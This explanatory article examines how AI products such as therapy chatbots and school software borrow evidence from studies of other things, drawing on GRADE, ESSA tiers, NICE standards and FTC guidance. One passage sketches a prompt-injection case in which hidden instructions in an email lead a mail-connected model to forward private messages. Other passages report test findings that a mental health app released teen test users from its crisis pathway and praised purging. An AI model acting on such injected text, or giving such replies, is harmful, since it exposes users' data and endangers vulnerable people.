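# Grading borrowed evidence when AI products claim to be safe or beneficial

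## What borrowed evidence is and where it can fail

Evidence for a claim about a product is borrowed when it comes from studies of something else. The seller of a therapy chatbot may point to trials of therapy with human clinicians, the seller of an AI tutor to trials of an older tutoring program, and the developer of a new AI model to safety tests of the previous one. Borrowing is often sensible. Makers of generic drugs have long relied on trials of the original medicine, and no company could run a new clinical trial for every software update. Whether the borrowing is sound depends on how closely the product resembles what researchers studied.

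A product claim is a seller's or developer's statement that a product helps its users in some way or does not harm them. Direct evidence for a claim comes from measuring the product itself, in the version, use and population the claim concerns. A source study is the study from which a product borrows evidence. *Science Washing in Digital Health*, a guide from Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises makers of digital health products, makes a similar distinction between "field evidence" and "product evidence". In its example of software that reads X-rays, the 90% precision of other companies' models does not prove the precision of a new one.

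The same study can be direct evidence for one claim and borrowed evidence for another. A trial of an app in adults is direct evidence that the app helps adults. If the company then relies on that trial to advertise the app to teenagers, it is borrowing evidence from its own trial.

### What a source study can establish

The strongest source studies are usually randomized trials, in which researchers assign participants by chance to the treatment or to a control group. The control group gets something else, such as usual care, a place on a waiting list or a dummy version of the treatment. Chance assignment tends to balance the groups, even on traits nobody measured, so a difference between them at the end probably comes from the treatment.

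Without a control group, a company can easily mistake ordinary recovery for an effect of its product. The review *Mental Health Mobile Apps for Preadolescents and Adolescents* describes a trial of an app called Mobiletype, in which 118 people aged 14 to 24 used either the full app or a version without its mental health self-monitoring. Depression, anxiety and stress fell overall during the study, with no significant difference between the groups. Someone who looked only at users of the full app could have credited the monitoring with the improvement.

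Researchers often report a difference as an effect size in standard deviations. They subtract the control group's average score from the treatment group's and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. *Mobile Apps That Promote Emotion Regulation, Positive Mental Health, and Well-being* cites earlier research with a pooled effect size of 0.32 for anxiety apps. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5 points, that is a difference of 1.6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average app user ends up better off than about 63% of the control group.

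The same result has a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.48. This is a range of effects compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to moderate.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines internal validity as the soundness of an analysis for the study sample, and external validity as its soundness for a broader population. Randomization secures only internal validity, while external validity depends on how the participants came to be in the study. A confidence interval doesn't address external validity either, because it reflects only chance variation. Recruiting ten times as many participants makes the interval about a third as wide, but doesn't reduce the doubt about whether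 the result applies to a different product.

### Four links between the study and the product

Older definitions of external validity reach beyond the choice of participants. In 1963 Campbell and Stanley, whom *External Validity* (2015) quotes, asked to what "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" an effect generalizes. Their list comes close to the assumptions that carry a source study's result to a product, which are here called transfer links:

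- **Same intervention:** the product does what the source study tested.
- **Same outcome:** the claim concerns the result that the source study measured.
- **Same people and setting:** the product's users, and the circumstances in which they use it, resemble those in the study.
- **Same version:** the product on sale is the one that researchers tested, without later changes that matter.

The version link should be treated separately for software, which can change overnight without changing its name. Randell, Bailey and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI apps in *Artificial intelligence and young people's mental health*, written for Orygen, an Australian youth mental health center. OpenAI released five new versions of the GPT model while they were working on it, between July 2025 and April 2026.

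The example from here on is Lindle, an invented chatbot that coaches people with anxiety. Its maker advertises it as "built on clinically proven methods" and adds: "Lasting calm for anyone over 13. Tested with 200 users. A safe place to talk." The first claim is based on a large, careful trial of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that works on the thoughts and habits that keep distress going. The 200 users took part in a pilot study by the company.

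| Words in the advertisement | Link they rely on | In the source study | In Lindle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clinically proven methods" | Same intervention | Therapists led twelve weekly sessions of CBT | Users chat for a few minutes when they like, and the model picks the exercises |
| "lasting calm" | Same outcome | Clinicians rated anxiety on the last day of treatment | The promise concerns the months afterwards |
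| "for anyone over 13" | Same people and setting | Adults with a diagnosed anxiety disorder attended a clinic | Teenagers and adults, most without a diagnosis, are alone with a phone |
| "tested with 200 users" | Same version | The pilot ran on last year's language model | The app runs on a newer model |

A single mismatch between the study and the product is enough to leave the claim unsupported. Suppose the CBT trial found an effect of 0.8 with a narrow interval, and Lindle's users, outcome and version all matched. If the therapists got their results by making patients face what they feared, and Lindle soothes its users instead, the 0.8 measures the effect of a treatment that Lindle does not give.

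Real chatbots may have this fault. In *AI Mental Health Apps*, Common Sense Media, which rates technology for children, uses obsessive-compulsive disorder as its example. People with the disorder seek reassurance, and reassurance keeps the disorder going. The established treatment, exposure and response prevention, withholds reassurance until the anxiety fades by itself. A chatbot that reassures at any hour does the reverse. The better the source study's evidence that withholding reassurance works, the stronger the reason to expect harm from an app that supplies it. The argument is still an inference from how the treatment works, since the assessment did not follow patients to see whether their symptoms grew.

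It is harder to say how often the intervention link breaks. Harty (2022), in *Evaluating Evidence Base in Digital Health Solutions*, cites a review of 100 digital programs that offered CBT or behavioral activation, a related therapy. Only 10% had features consistent with the core principles of those therapies. Harty worked for SilverCloud Health, a seller of digital CBT programs that had an interest in distinguishing itself from less rigorous competitors. But the review is about other people's products, and the figure would still be low after a large allowance for bias.

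Small doubts about each link also add up. If an evaluator gives each of the four links an 80% chance of holding, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the doubts share a cause, the chance would be higher, but never above 80%. A link can also hold partially, in which case some of the effect may remain.

### "Based on research", "tested" and "shown to work"

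Buyers meet three wordings that sound alike and promise very different things.

A product can truthfully be called "based on research" if somebody studied something related, even if nobody has ever measured the product itself. Harty calls such products "evidence-informed" rather than "evidence-based". The app descriptions that Randell and colleagues collected often use this language: one app is described as "science-backed", and another as using scientifically validated methodologies. The description of the journaling app Stoic is more precise, because it claims scientific support only for the app's breathing exercises.

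"Tested" means that somebody measured the product, whatever the result. An advertisement could truthfully call Elomia, a chatbot for emotional support, "tested" because it has been through a controlled trial in young people with mild symptoms. Its users felt better after four weeks, but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. The word also doesn't specify who did the testing or what data they used. Digital Health News' *Experts caution against 'snake oil' claims in AI research* (2026) reports that the data scientist Joe Zhang warned at a British conference in March 2026 that developers may have validated some health research tools only on the data they used to build them.

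An AI product can receive clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without proof that it improves clinical outcomes, warns a summit report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* cited by Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*. They also describe a study of roughly 1,000 FDA-cleared AI medical devices, in which most of the devices that publicly traded companies later recalled had never gone through clinical testing.

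"Shown to work" should mean that the product itself, tested against a suitable control, improved the claimed outcome in the people the claim covers. Sellers use this and similar phrases more loosely. In March 2026, reporters for KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's store. One was advertised as "proven effective by researchers" and as relieving anxiety and stress 2.3 times faster, but the seller didn't say faster than what, so readers have no effect to check.

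Lindle's advertisement switches between these wordings within four sentences. "Built on clinically proven methods" amounts to "based on research", because the proof is for the methods rather than the product. "Tested with 200 users" gives no result. The only claimed effect is "lasting calm", which neither study supports.

### Benefit claims and safety claims

A benefit claim is usually about improvement for the average user, while a safety claim is about harm being absent or rare, often among users who are far from average. A trial of 100 people can show a useful average benefit and still miss a harm that affects one user in several thousand, so showing safety requires much larger samples or deliberate searches for failure.

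Borrowing evidence is also riskier for safety claims, because the harm may come from whatever differs between the product and its source study. In the CBT trial behind Lindle, a therapist met each patient in person and could notice if someone had become suicidal. Any safety record the trial has is partly due to the therapist, and Lindle provides the exercises without one.

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab looked for failures of this sort between January and April 2026. Researchers held more than 3,100 exchanges with five mental health apps, using test accounts for users aged 8 to 15. The consumer app Wysa has content from clinical teams and has been the subject of peer-reviewed research. Yet it let test users leave its suicide crisis pathway after a single denial, and its replies celebrated purging and rapid weight loss. The assessment concludes that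 "clinical framing does not equal clinical safety." Test conversations cannot show how often real teenagers are harmed, but they show that an app with clinical content and published research can still give such replies.

Two apps that schools provide, Alongside and Sonar, did much better, chiefly because staff backed up the software. When researchers simulated a crisis, a staff member phoned the guardian within 15 minutes. But Alongside's software still marked at least one mention of suicidal thoughts as carrying no risk. A company that copied the software without the staff could not borrow the safety result, because the setting would have changed. Evidence of harm needs the same care, since the findings on Wysa's consumer app do not automatically apply to the separate product it sells for schools and health boards, which the researchers did not test.

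Developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement, could borrow evidence on a larger scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. Nearly all run on one of three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), and only four have public safety evaluations of the agent itself. For the other 26, buyers have to rely mostly on tests of the underlying model, which had different tools and permissions or none at all. The index covers public information, so some developers may have run private tests. Founders of small therapy apps raised the concern with KFF Health News that a company that imports a model may also import its safety flaws.

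### How common borrowing is

The best-known count, in Marshall, Dunstan and Bartik's *Apps With Maps* (2020), predates today's chatbots. In December 2018 and July 2019, the researchers searched the Apple and Google stores as an ordinary customer would and found 293 apps that offered treatment for anxiety or depression. The descriptions of 162 named an established approach such as CBT or mindfulness. The researchers found published evidence on the app itself for only 10 of those 162 (6%). CBT was the most common label, used by 88 apps, 5 of which had such evidence.

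Even ten is a generous count. Marshall, Dunstan and Bartik reported in *The Digital Psychiatrist* (2019) that two of the ten apps had only pilot studies without a control group, and that people with no stake in the product had studied just three. But they looked up research mentioned in the apps' store descriptions, and they acknowledge that this method could miss apps with published trials.

Newer counts are similar. Of the 13 AI mental health apps that Randell and colleagues found in a store search in October 2025, 12 claimed expert input or established techniques, and one, Elomia, had controlled trials in young people. One Elomia trial found no significant difference. A second had better results, but its participants also used another app, so the effects of the two apps can't be separated. The count leaves out trials in adults, and at least one of the other apps, MindDoc, has a published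 randomized trial. *Perinatal mental health apps* (Chang, 2026) reports a review that found 38 apps aimed at pregnant women and new mothers in the United States, 3 of which had peer-reviewed evidence on effectiveness.

Radiology has a better record. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, checked every AI product in a public register that carried the CE mark, the certification for sale in the European Union. In 2020, 64 of 100 products had no peer-reviewed evidence. By March 2023, that share had fallen to 34% of 173 products. Most papers still measured technical performance or accuracy, and only 31% of products had evidence of effects beyond these, such as on doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. This gap is in the outcome link, because a hospital buys the software to improve care and a study of accuracy doesn't show whether care improves.

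*How do providers of artificial intelligence (AI) solutions propose and legitimize the values…* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Gerritsen and colleagues, 2022) analyzed how vendors were promoting 393 radiology applications as of August 2021. Vendors cited partnerships with medical and academic institutions in 75% of cases, legal approvals in 72% and scientific evidence in 52%. A partnership with a famous hospital lends a product some of the hospital's standing, but this is a looser kind of borrowing than citing a trial because there may be no result to transfer.

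Radiology improved most among the 85 products that were on the market at both counts, where the share without evidence fell from 61% to 19%, so time on the market is part of the explanation. Regulation may be another part. European law requires clinical evidence before a radiology product can carry the CE mark, even if the manufacturer's file stays confidential. Australia regulated none of the apps in the Orygen survey as medical devices, and most of them avoid regulation because their developers describe them as wellbeing or self-help tools.

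## How evidence tiers rate research done on a different product

Official systems for ranking evidence treat borrowed evidence differently. Medical reviewers who use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) lower their rating when a study does not match the decision they face. US education law has a bottom tier for programs and products with a research-based rationale but no proven effect. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) asks for more evidence when a digital health product does more for patients or could do them more harm.

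### How GRADE lowers a rating for indirectness

A GRADE rating expresses how certain reviewers are about a treatment's effect on a particular outcome. The levels are high, moderate, low and very low, and reviewers reach one in four steps:

1. They define the question by its population, intervention, comparator and outcome. The comparator is whatever the treatment is up against, such as a placebo or usual care.
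2. They choose a starting level from the study design. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, start randomized trials at high. Non-randomized studies normally start at low.
3. They subtract a level, or sometimes two, for each serious problem. Indirectness is one of five such problems, as Cochrane's *Evaluating indirectness when rating the certainty of evidence using GRADE* notes. The others are flaws in the way researchers ran the studies, results that disagree, results too imprecise to settle the question, and signs that unfavorable results went unpublished.
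4. They can add a level in special cases, for example when a non-randomized study finds a very large effect.

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question and the best available evidence. The mismatch can be in any of the question's four parts, and the paper estimates how often each kind justifies a lower rating.

| Part of the question | Typical mismatch | Likelihood of a lower rating |
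|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the trial, children in the clinic | Low |
| Intervention | Another dose, poor adherence, older technology | Intermediate |
| Comparator | A placebo or outdated treatment in place of the best current one | Substantial if an effective treatment exists |
| Outcome | A surrogate outcome or a shorter follow-up | High |

Three rows correspond to transfer links. The version link falls under intervention, where Guyatt and colleagues discuss glucose monitors for diabetes. The devices changed so quickly that guideline panels had to choose between discarding the older studies and keeping them at a lower rating. The comparator is an addition to the four links and matters to anyone choosing between products. If the CBT trial behind Lindle, the invented anxiety chatbot, used a waiting-list control group, it can't show whether Lindle works better than a self-help book.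 Population mismatches seldom lower a rating, because a treatment's relative effect tends to be similar across groups. Most of the evidence for that rule comes from drugs and medical procedures, so the rule may not hold for chatbots.

For example, reviewers wanted to know how much more bleeding mechanical heart valves cause than biological ones in dialysis patients, since patients with mechanical valves must take blood thinners long term. The studies that compared the two valves in dialysis patients were observational and gave only very low certainty about bleeding, so the reviewers turned to five randomized trials that compared the blood thinner warfarin with a placebo in other kinds of patients. Bleeding was 2.99 times as frequent with warfarin (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty. The reviewers lowered the rating one level because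 the participants were not dialysis patients, which left moderate certainty that mechanical valves increase bleeding.

So the borrowed evidence was rated two levels above the direct evidence, because the mismatch was small. The drug was of the kind that valve patients take, and only the patients differed. Guyatt and colleagues suggest that evidence of harm often carries over better than evidence of benefit, since a drug's side effects are likely to be similar whatever illness it treats. That reasoning does not apply to Lindle, which lacks the therapist who helped keep the trial's patients safe.

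A rating can also fall sharply even when nobody finds a fault in the trials. In 2020 and 2021, randomized trials showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The part of the virus that the antibodies attach to then changed in the omicron variants, and the antibodies worked much less well in laboratory tests. Without waiting for new trials, the WHO's expert panel reclassified the old ones as very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the treatments.

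Directness also depends on who is using the evidence. In a trial with more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, an invitation to colonoscopy screening reduced the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, although many of those invited never came. This is direct evidence for a health minister planning a screening program, but indirect evidence for a person deciding whether to attend. Among Norwegians who did attend, the estimated reduction was 45%. App companies have the reverse problem when they borrow evidence from trials whose participants came every week, because many app users soon stop opening the app.

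For Lindle, a reviewer might start the large, careful CBT trial at high, then lower it to low for indirectness, taking off one level for the intervention and one for the outcome. If the company's own pilot had no control group, it would start at low and drop to very low for risk of bias, even before the reviewer considered the change of language model. The borrowed trial would then rank above the direct evidence, though neither would come close to supporting the advertisement. GRADE has no formula for the size of the deduction, so another reviewer could reasonably refuse to count therapist-led sessions as evidence about a chatbot at all.

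Guyatt and colleagues would still rather use very uncertain indirect evidence than no evidence, but they cite the misplaced enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin during the pandemic as a warning. They also cite research on guideline recommendations that panels had labeled "expert opinion". Most of those recommendations relied on indirect evidence that the panels had not acknowledged.

### The four ESSA tiers

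The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main US federal law on schools, uses a ladder of four tiers to define "evidence-based". The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) sets out the wording:

- Tier 1, strong evidence, requires at least one well-designed experiment, usually a randomized trial.
- Tier 2, moderate evidence, requires a quasi-experiment, in which researchers find a similar comparison group instead of assigning students by chance.
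- Tier 3, promising evidence, requires a correlational study that adjusts statistically for differences between users and non-users.
- Tier 4, "demonstrates a rationale", requires research findings that suggest the activity is likely to work, together with "ongoing efforts to examine the effects".

The top three tiers all require a statistically significant benefit, but Tier 4 requires no result for the product itself. A company can reach Tier 4 with only borrowed evidence, as long as someone is studying the product or preparing to.

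For its competitive grants, the Department adds further conditions, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions that apply to all Department programs*. A single study normally counts toward the top two tiers only if it covers at least 350 people at more than one site. Its sample must also overlap with the people the grant will serve, the settings or both. If a study meets all the other conditions, its tier depends on design and overlap together:

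| Study design | Overlap in people and settings | Overlap in one of them | Overlap in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Strong | Moderate | Promising |
| Quasi-experiment | Moderate | Moderate | Promising |
| Correlational study | Promising | Promising | Promising |

These rules are stricter about whether a study's people and settings match the applicant's than about whether its intervention does. The regulations rate a "project component", which can be a product, a practice or a strategy. One route to strong evidence is a practice guide from the What Works Clearinghouse, the Department's service for reviewing education research. These guides recommend teaching practices, so an applicant could cite one for a practice that its software is supposed to deliver, even if nobody has tested the software. The definitions also have no rule about product versions, so a trial from before a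 product had AI features could still count.

### What a Tier 4 badge requires

The central document at Tier 4 is a logic model, a diagram or narrative that connects what a product does to the results its makers expect. The U.S. Department of Education's *Tier 4* gives the example of a school district that wants to strengthen students' "science identity", their sense of being someone who does science. Teachers like a new app, and early research links science identity to later paths in science, but the district finds no rigorous study of the app. It draws up a logic model and plans a pilot with 100 students in four classrooms. The students use the app three times a week for eight weeks, and their scores improve between the first survey and the last. Without a comparison group, the district can't tell whether the app caused the improvement, but it learns that the app is usable and plans a stronger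 study.

Several organizations certify that a product has reached Tier 4, and their requirements differ. Leanlab Education's *ESSA Tier IV* badge requires a logic model based on rigorous research and a study of the product that is planned or under way. Instructure, an education technology company, uses almost the same two criteria. Its reviewers confirmed in the *Peerceptiv Foundational Evidence 1 Star Validation Packet* (2025) that Peerceptiv, a peer assessment tool, met both.

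The nonprofit Digital Promise asks for more. According to its *Research-Based Design* requirements, a company must supply:

- a logic model supported by at least five empirical citations;
- an annotated bibliography that shows the research behind five distinct design decisions;
- a well-designed qualitative study of how learners or educators experience the product;
- a public account of the product's research basis;
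- a signed letter on the privacy of student data.

The qualitative study is direct evidence of people's experience of the product, but not of how much they learn. The requirement of five citations is also easy to meet in a field as large as education research, and a company can choose favorable ones. The certificate expires after two years, although companies can reapply.

Leanlab Education's *Celebrating Excellence* lists MagicSchool AI, a platform with more than 80 AI tools for teachers, as a holder of the Leanlab badge. The platform is described there as reducing teacher burnout and making classrooms more efficient. The badge indicates that the company has a research-based account of how this should happen and at least a plan to check it. A school can't infer from the badge that the tools save teachers time, let alone that pupils learn more. The criteria also don't require separate evidence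 for each tool, though the tools could differ widely in usefulness.

Lindle could probably qualify too if its maker sold it to schools. The company could cite five trials of CBT, link five of the app's features to those trials, and interview some satisfied students. Each document could be accurate even if no one had measured any student's anxiety.

### How many products reach each tier

Tier 4 evidence satisfies most official rules. Every state requires evidence-based programs, but THE Journal (2024) reports that only 16 set a minimum of Tier 4 and one sets a minimum of Tier 3. The rest promote evidence in more general terms.

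LearnPlatform, Instructure's service for tracking the software schools use, counted products by evidence tier (Instructure, 2023). Of the 100 products schools used most, 26 had qualifying research. Seventeen of those had only Tier 4 research, and the other nine had a measured benefit.

The latest count comes from Instructure's *2026 Evidence Report* (2026), which it produced with the nonprofit InnovateEDU. The report covers 150 widely used tools, some built for education and others, such as general consumer apps, merely used there. The results in Instructure's March 2026 announcement are as follows:

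| Highest tier reached | Share of purpose-built education tools |
|---|---|
| Tier 1, strong | 2% |
| Tier 2, moderate | 5% |
| Tier 3, promising | 14% |
| Tier 4, rationale | 19% |
| None | 60% |

Only 2% of the consumer tools had evidence at any tier. The announcement's tier figures are best read as shares of all purpose-built tools, although the wording is ambiguous, because they add up to 40%, the share of those tools that have any evidence. About one purpose-built tool in five therefore has a study that found a benefit, and nearly as many have only a rationale. Tier 4 accounted for 65% of the qualifying products in 2023 and 48% in 2026. Products may be gaining stronger evidence, but the comparison is rough because the two reports sampled different sets of tools.

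Instructure counted only studies that a recognized outside reviewer had verified, so it may have missed good research that nobody submitted. It also has a commercial interest in the tiers, and its page for software providers offers to help them "Meet ESSA requirements in weeks". That timetable suits a logic model much better than a trial of learning over a school year.

Counts of whole products can also overstate the evidence for their AI features. The nonprofit EdReports examined teaching materials from ten vendors that had added AI, and only one vendor supplied third-party evidence that the AI features improved educational outcomes, as Apfel reported in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (2026). EdReports' chief academic officer said that behind-the-scenes AI updates make it hard for schools to be sure a product still works. A reading program could keep an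 evidence tier it earned years ago even as a new chatbot takes over much of the teaching.

### NICE: more evidence for riskier functions

NICE advises the health service in England on which treatments and technologies to use. It published its evidence standards framework for digital health technologies in 2018 and revised it in 2022 to cover AI more fully. The framework first ranks products by what they do, unlike the ESSA tiers, which rank the evidence a product already has. Tier A is for software that saves staff time or money, such as a system for managing hospital beds. Tier B is for products that help people communicate, keep health diaries or live more healthily. Tier C is for products that diagnose or treat a condition, or guide decisions about care.

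Higher tiers have stricter requirements. Makers of Tier C products must provide evidence that the product is effective and that its benefits appear in real use. They must also agree on a plan for tracking changes in its performance, which addresses the version link.

The 2019 edition was more explicit about study designs. A product for self-management or behavior change needed at least a good observational or quasi-experimental study. A product that treated a condition needed at least a quasi-experiment, ideally a randomized trial. NICE advised evaluators to apply the higher standard if users were vulnerable, had no professional support or could be seriously harmed by a failure. Self-management products also had to use techniques consistent with recognized theory and practice. Borrowed evidence thus helped justify a product's design, but the company still had to study the product itself.

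This approach suits AI products well, because a scheduling assistant and a therapy chatbot can run on the same model and carry very different risks. Its weakness is that a product's tier can depend on how its maker describes it. Lindle belongs in Tier C if its maker says it treats anxiety. But the maker could argue for Tier B, which demands much less, by saying that Lindle helps people keep a mood diary, even though the conversations would be the same. Evaluators need to look at how people use the product as well as how it is described.

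### Study quality and relevance on one ladder

A single scale of evidence tiers combines the quality of a study with its relevance to the product, so a buyer who sees only the tier can't tell which is lacking. Under the grant rules for ESSA, for example, "moderate" evidence can be a randomized trial with the right students in a different type of school, or a quasi-experiment with the right students in the right type of school. The trial needs to be repeated in the buyer's type of school, while the quasi-experiment needs a stronger design.

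Products in Tier 4 can differ even more in the strength of their supporting evidence. Suppose one AI math tutor closely reproduces a program that succeeded in 20 randomized trials, while the maker of another cites five loosely related papers on motivation. Both tutors reach Tier 4 if studies of them are planned. A third tutor with a single favorable correlational study ranks above both at Tier 3, even though keen students may have used it more and the researchers' adjustments may not have accounted for that. Many experts would expect the first tutor to help the most.

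The tiers are not a reliable guide to research quality alone, either. As Education Week (2021) objected, one study that shows a benefit satisfies the law, and without one, a sound rationale and a plan to evaluate the product are often enough. Under the grant rules, a significant negative result can disqualify a product, but studies that find no effect do not. Suppose researchers run ten independent trials of a useless product, each with one outcome and a 2.5% chance of a falsely favorable result. The chance that at least one trial looks like a success is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. GRADE reviewers would weigh all ten trials together. Organizations that review education research also disagree on which study designs to accept, and researchers cited by Education Week (2024) concluded that this limits the usefulness of the label "evidence-based."

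GRADE also ends in a single rating, so a strong trial of the wrong treatment and a weak study of the right one can both be rated low. But GRADE reviewers publish their reasons. In one review of two procedures for a narrowed heart valve, the reviewers wanted to know about patients' long-term symptoms but found only measurements of the valve's opening. They rated the evidence very low and listed serious indirectness, imprecision and inconsistency. Readers can therefore see that a larger trial with the same measurement would improve the precision, but the evidence would still be indirect. An ESSA badge could give the same information if it came with a sentence on what researchers had tested and how it differed from the current product.

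### Whether Tier 4 leads to better evidence

Defenders of Tier 4 argue that a new product can't have a completed trial on its first day, and that if schools bought only products with completed trials, developers would have nowhere to run trials of new ones. The Department of Education likewise presents Tier 4 as a starting point from which schools and companies can work toward Tier 3.

Some companies move up a tier. Classtime, which makes software for practice in math, English and science, announced a Tier 4 certificate from Digital Promise in August 2025 and described it as a sign that research on learning had shaped the design (Classtime, 2025). By January 2026 it also had Tier 3, which required a study of the product, and it said that only about a dozen companies were at that level with Digital Promise (Classtime, 2026). Discovery Education, a much larger supplier, renewed its Tier 4 status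 that same month with an updated logic model, while its Tier 3 study was still only planned. Two cases can't show how often companies move up, but Discovery Education's shows that a company can stay at Tier 4 by renewing its plans. The law sets no deadline for finishing the study, and even a certificate that expires puts little pressure on a company to finish it if a new plan is enough for renewal.

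The defense also assumes that a logic model is a useful foundation for later research. The nonprofit Bellwether argued in October 2025 that it is, especially for AI. Schools often judge AI tools by how many people log in, but with a logic model, developers and school leaders have to state what the tool should change and by when. In Bellwether's version, short-term outcomes appear within a year and long-term outcomes after more than four years.

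In *NEPC Review*, a critique published by the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, Robinson (2025) agrees that login counts reveal little about learning but finds Bellwether's case weak. Bellwether's report relied on expert interviews without explaining how it chose the experts or what it asked them, and it assumed that schools should adopt AI. Robinson also cites research on the limits of logic models, which tend to show activities leading directly to benefits, omit competing causes and stay fixed while circumstances change. Most also leave out the ways a program could do harm, which evaluators call "dark logic".

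Robinson accepts that logic models can still have value in some contexts despite these objections. A good one helps researchers decide what to measure, even if its reasoning later proves wrong. But leaving out harm is a serious flaw when a product also claims to be safe. Lindle's logic model would probably run from a worried message, to a reassuring reply, to a calmer user. A version with dark logic would add a second path, in which the user comes to depend on reassurance and the anxiety persists. Researchers who saw both paths would know to follow users for months and to check on those who chat the most.

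## When a product counts as the same thing that was tested

Neither GRADE nor the ESSA tiers set a fixed limit on how far a product may differ from what researchers tested. Regulators have had to set limits because companies want to advertise using other people's trials and to sell copies of existing drugs and devices. US advertising law leaves the limit largely to expert judgment, while drug regulators use a numerical test. Device regulators use a looser comparison, which has a mixed record.

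### The FTC's questions about relevance

The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, takes action against misleading advertising. Its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022) covers health apps as well as supplements. The agency warns there that advertisers often have valid studies that don't support their claims, and it tells them to compare the study with the product on five points:

- **Formulation:** Does the product have the same ingredient, or combination of ingredients, as the one in the study?
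- **Dose:** Do users get as much of it as the participants did?
- **Administration:** Do they take it in the same way?
- **Outcome:** How closely do the measured results relate to the advertised benefit?
- **Population:** Do the participants resemble the people the advertisement is aimed at?

The first three questions split the intervention link into formulation, dose and administration. For Lindle, the invented anxiety chatbot, formulation would be the exercises and the way the model presents them. Dose would be the number and length of the sessions, and administration would be delivery on a phone instead of by a therapist. A new language model is in effect a change of formulation, although the list has no separate question about versions.

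The FTC's guidance allows a company to borrow evidence from trials of a similar product. In one example, a company has a good placebo-controlled trial of its own joint supplement, and European researchers have run several large trials of a similar formulation and dose. An independent expert has checked the European research and judged the evidence as a whole sufficient. The FTC considers the company's claim likely to be substantiated, its term for having adequate evidence.

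Four other examples describe borrowing that fails or needs more support. In Example 35, a company advertises brain-training software as "clinically proven to improve memory" and pictures a man who has mislaid his keys. The trial did find gains, but on three laboratory tests of working memory, which people use to hold and work with numbers in their heads. Remembering where you left your keys takes a different kind of memory. The maker of an AI tutor would have the same problem if it advertised better mathematical reasoning because the tutor raised scores on the algebra exercises it drills.

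Example 36 concerns a probiotic drink. Two well-controlled studies in Japan found that a probiotic in time-released capsules relieved the symptoms of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. The drink contains a different strain of bacteria in a different form, and its American buyers usually eat a different diet from the patients in the studies. An AI company would be in a similar position if it cited a Japanese trial of a text chatbot with scheduled sessions to sell Americans an always-available voice assistant that runs on another model. As with the probiotics, calling both products "AI coaches" would not be a good reason to expect the same result.

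In Example 37, an energy drink combines two stimulants that studies have found safe separately. Together they may affect the body differently, so the maker may need a study of the drink itself. Software components can interact too. Suppose a language model summarizes emails safely when it can't send any, and a mail program sends messages safely when a person clicks the button. Once a developer connects them, an email with hidden instructions could lead the model to forward private messages to a stranger, a failure that neither of the original safety tests could have found.

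Example 38 concerns a plant extract that supported the immune system in several good trials. Nobody knows which of its many chemicals are responsible. A competitor extracts the same plant by another method and gets a noticeably different mix, so the trials alone can't support the competitor's claims. The same problem arises with a smaller, cheaper AI model trained to imitate a larger one. If pupils learned more with a tutor that ran on the large model, the reason might be its accurate explanations, its well-timed hints or its patience. The small model could reproduce the explanations but time its hints less well.

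If researchers know which component produces an effect, a copy needs to match that component and avoid interfering with it. Otherwise, the copy has to match everything that might matter, or its maker has to test the copy itself.

Example 22 is the closest to ordinary AI advertising. In it, the marketer of a brain-training program accurately reports that a respected medical institution recommends mental stimulation to help memory, but the FTC would still require sound human research on the program itself. By that standard, the claim that Lindle is "built on clinically proven methods" would require a trial of Lindle if readers took the phrase to mean that the app works.

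### Lumosity's games and everyday life

Some of these examples resemble a case that the FTC settled in January 2016 against Lumos Labs, the company behind Lumosity. Lumosity offered subscribers 40 games that supposedly trained particular areas of the brain. The company advertised that 10 to 15 minutes of play, three or four times a week, could help people reach their "full potential in every aspect of life".

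According to the FTC, the company claimed that the games improved performance at school, at work and in sport, and that they protected against dementia and other age-related decline. It also claimed that they reduced impairment from conditions such as stroke, brain injury and ADHD, and that scientific studies proved all this. The FTC alleged that the company lacked the science to support these claims. *A Crackdown on Companies Claiming They Can Improve Your Brain?* (Alsever, 2016) quotes Julie Brill, then an FTC commissioner, warning against implying that "improvements in the game setting transfer to real-world benefits".

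The settlement imposed a $50 million judgment on Lumos Labs. Because of the company's finances, the FTC agreed to suspend the judgment once Lumos Labs had paid $2 million. The company also had to give subscribers an easy way to cancel. The FTC explained that Lumos Labs would need human clinical testing for future claims about a broad range of cognitive benefits.

Lumos Labs neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement to GamesIndustry.biz, quoted in *Lumos Labs to pay $2m Deceptive Advertising settlement*, the company said the dispute was about "certain advertising language" in old campaigns, not the rigor of its research. It also pointed out that the FTC had not challenged its claim that the games improve cognition.

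The company did have some serious research. In a study with 4,715 participants, people who played the games did better on tests of memory and problem-solving than people who did crosswords. The psychologist Thomas Redick told Alsever that it was perhaps Lumosity's most rigorous study, but its participants already had Lumosity accounts and may have expected to improve. He saw little evidence that the games did more than make people slightly better at the same or similar tasks. Daniel Simons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry later that year in *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?*

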